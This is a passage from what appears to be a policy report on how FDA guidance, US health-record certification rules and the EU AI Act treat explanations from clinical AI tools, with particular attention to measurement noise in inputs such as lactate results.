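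For slower decisions, the quality of the explanation can matter legally. FDA recommends that software identify its inputs and their data quality requirements, describe how its developers built and validated it, and tell the user about missing, corrupted or unexpected values. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, which it classes as a device partly because users can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. An attribution might supply that information, but the guidance doesn't cover whether the same variables would appear after a repeat measurement.

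The FDA example that comes closest to addressing noise is about software for chronic lung disease. The software uses a patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up, and it warns the user about days without data and high variability in the daily counts. An ordinary lactate result with a typical measurement error is not missing, corrupted or unexpected, so a developer could follow FDA's recommendations on input data without mentioning that error.

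The criterion on independent review also limits when explanations can be withheld. If exempt software hides the basis of a recommendation because the ranking is unstable, the professional may no longer be able to review that basis independently. Its developers should at least keep showing the inputs and reasoning behind the recommendation, or else withhold the recommendation too.

Electronic health records have separate certification rules. A federal rule from 2024 required developers of certified records to give users access to 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, inputs and validation. None of the 31 covered how measurement noise affects a tool's explanations. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply.

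### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on developers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, which can include AI in medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.

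These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It covers only systems on a particular list in the Act, which includes emergency triage of patients but not medical devices in general. Many patients whose doctors respond to a deterioration alarm would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article. Where the right does apply, a hospital could satisfy it by accurately explaining a decision based on wrong data, such as a lactate result from another patient's tube.
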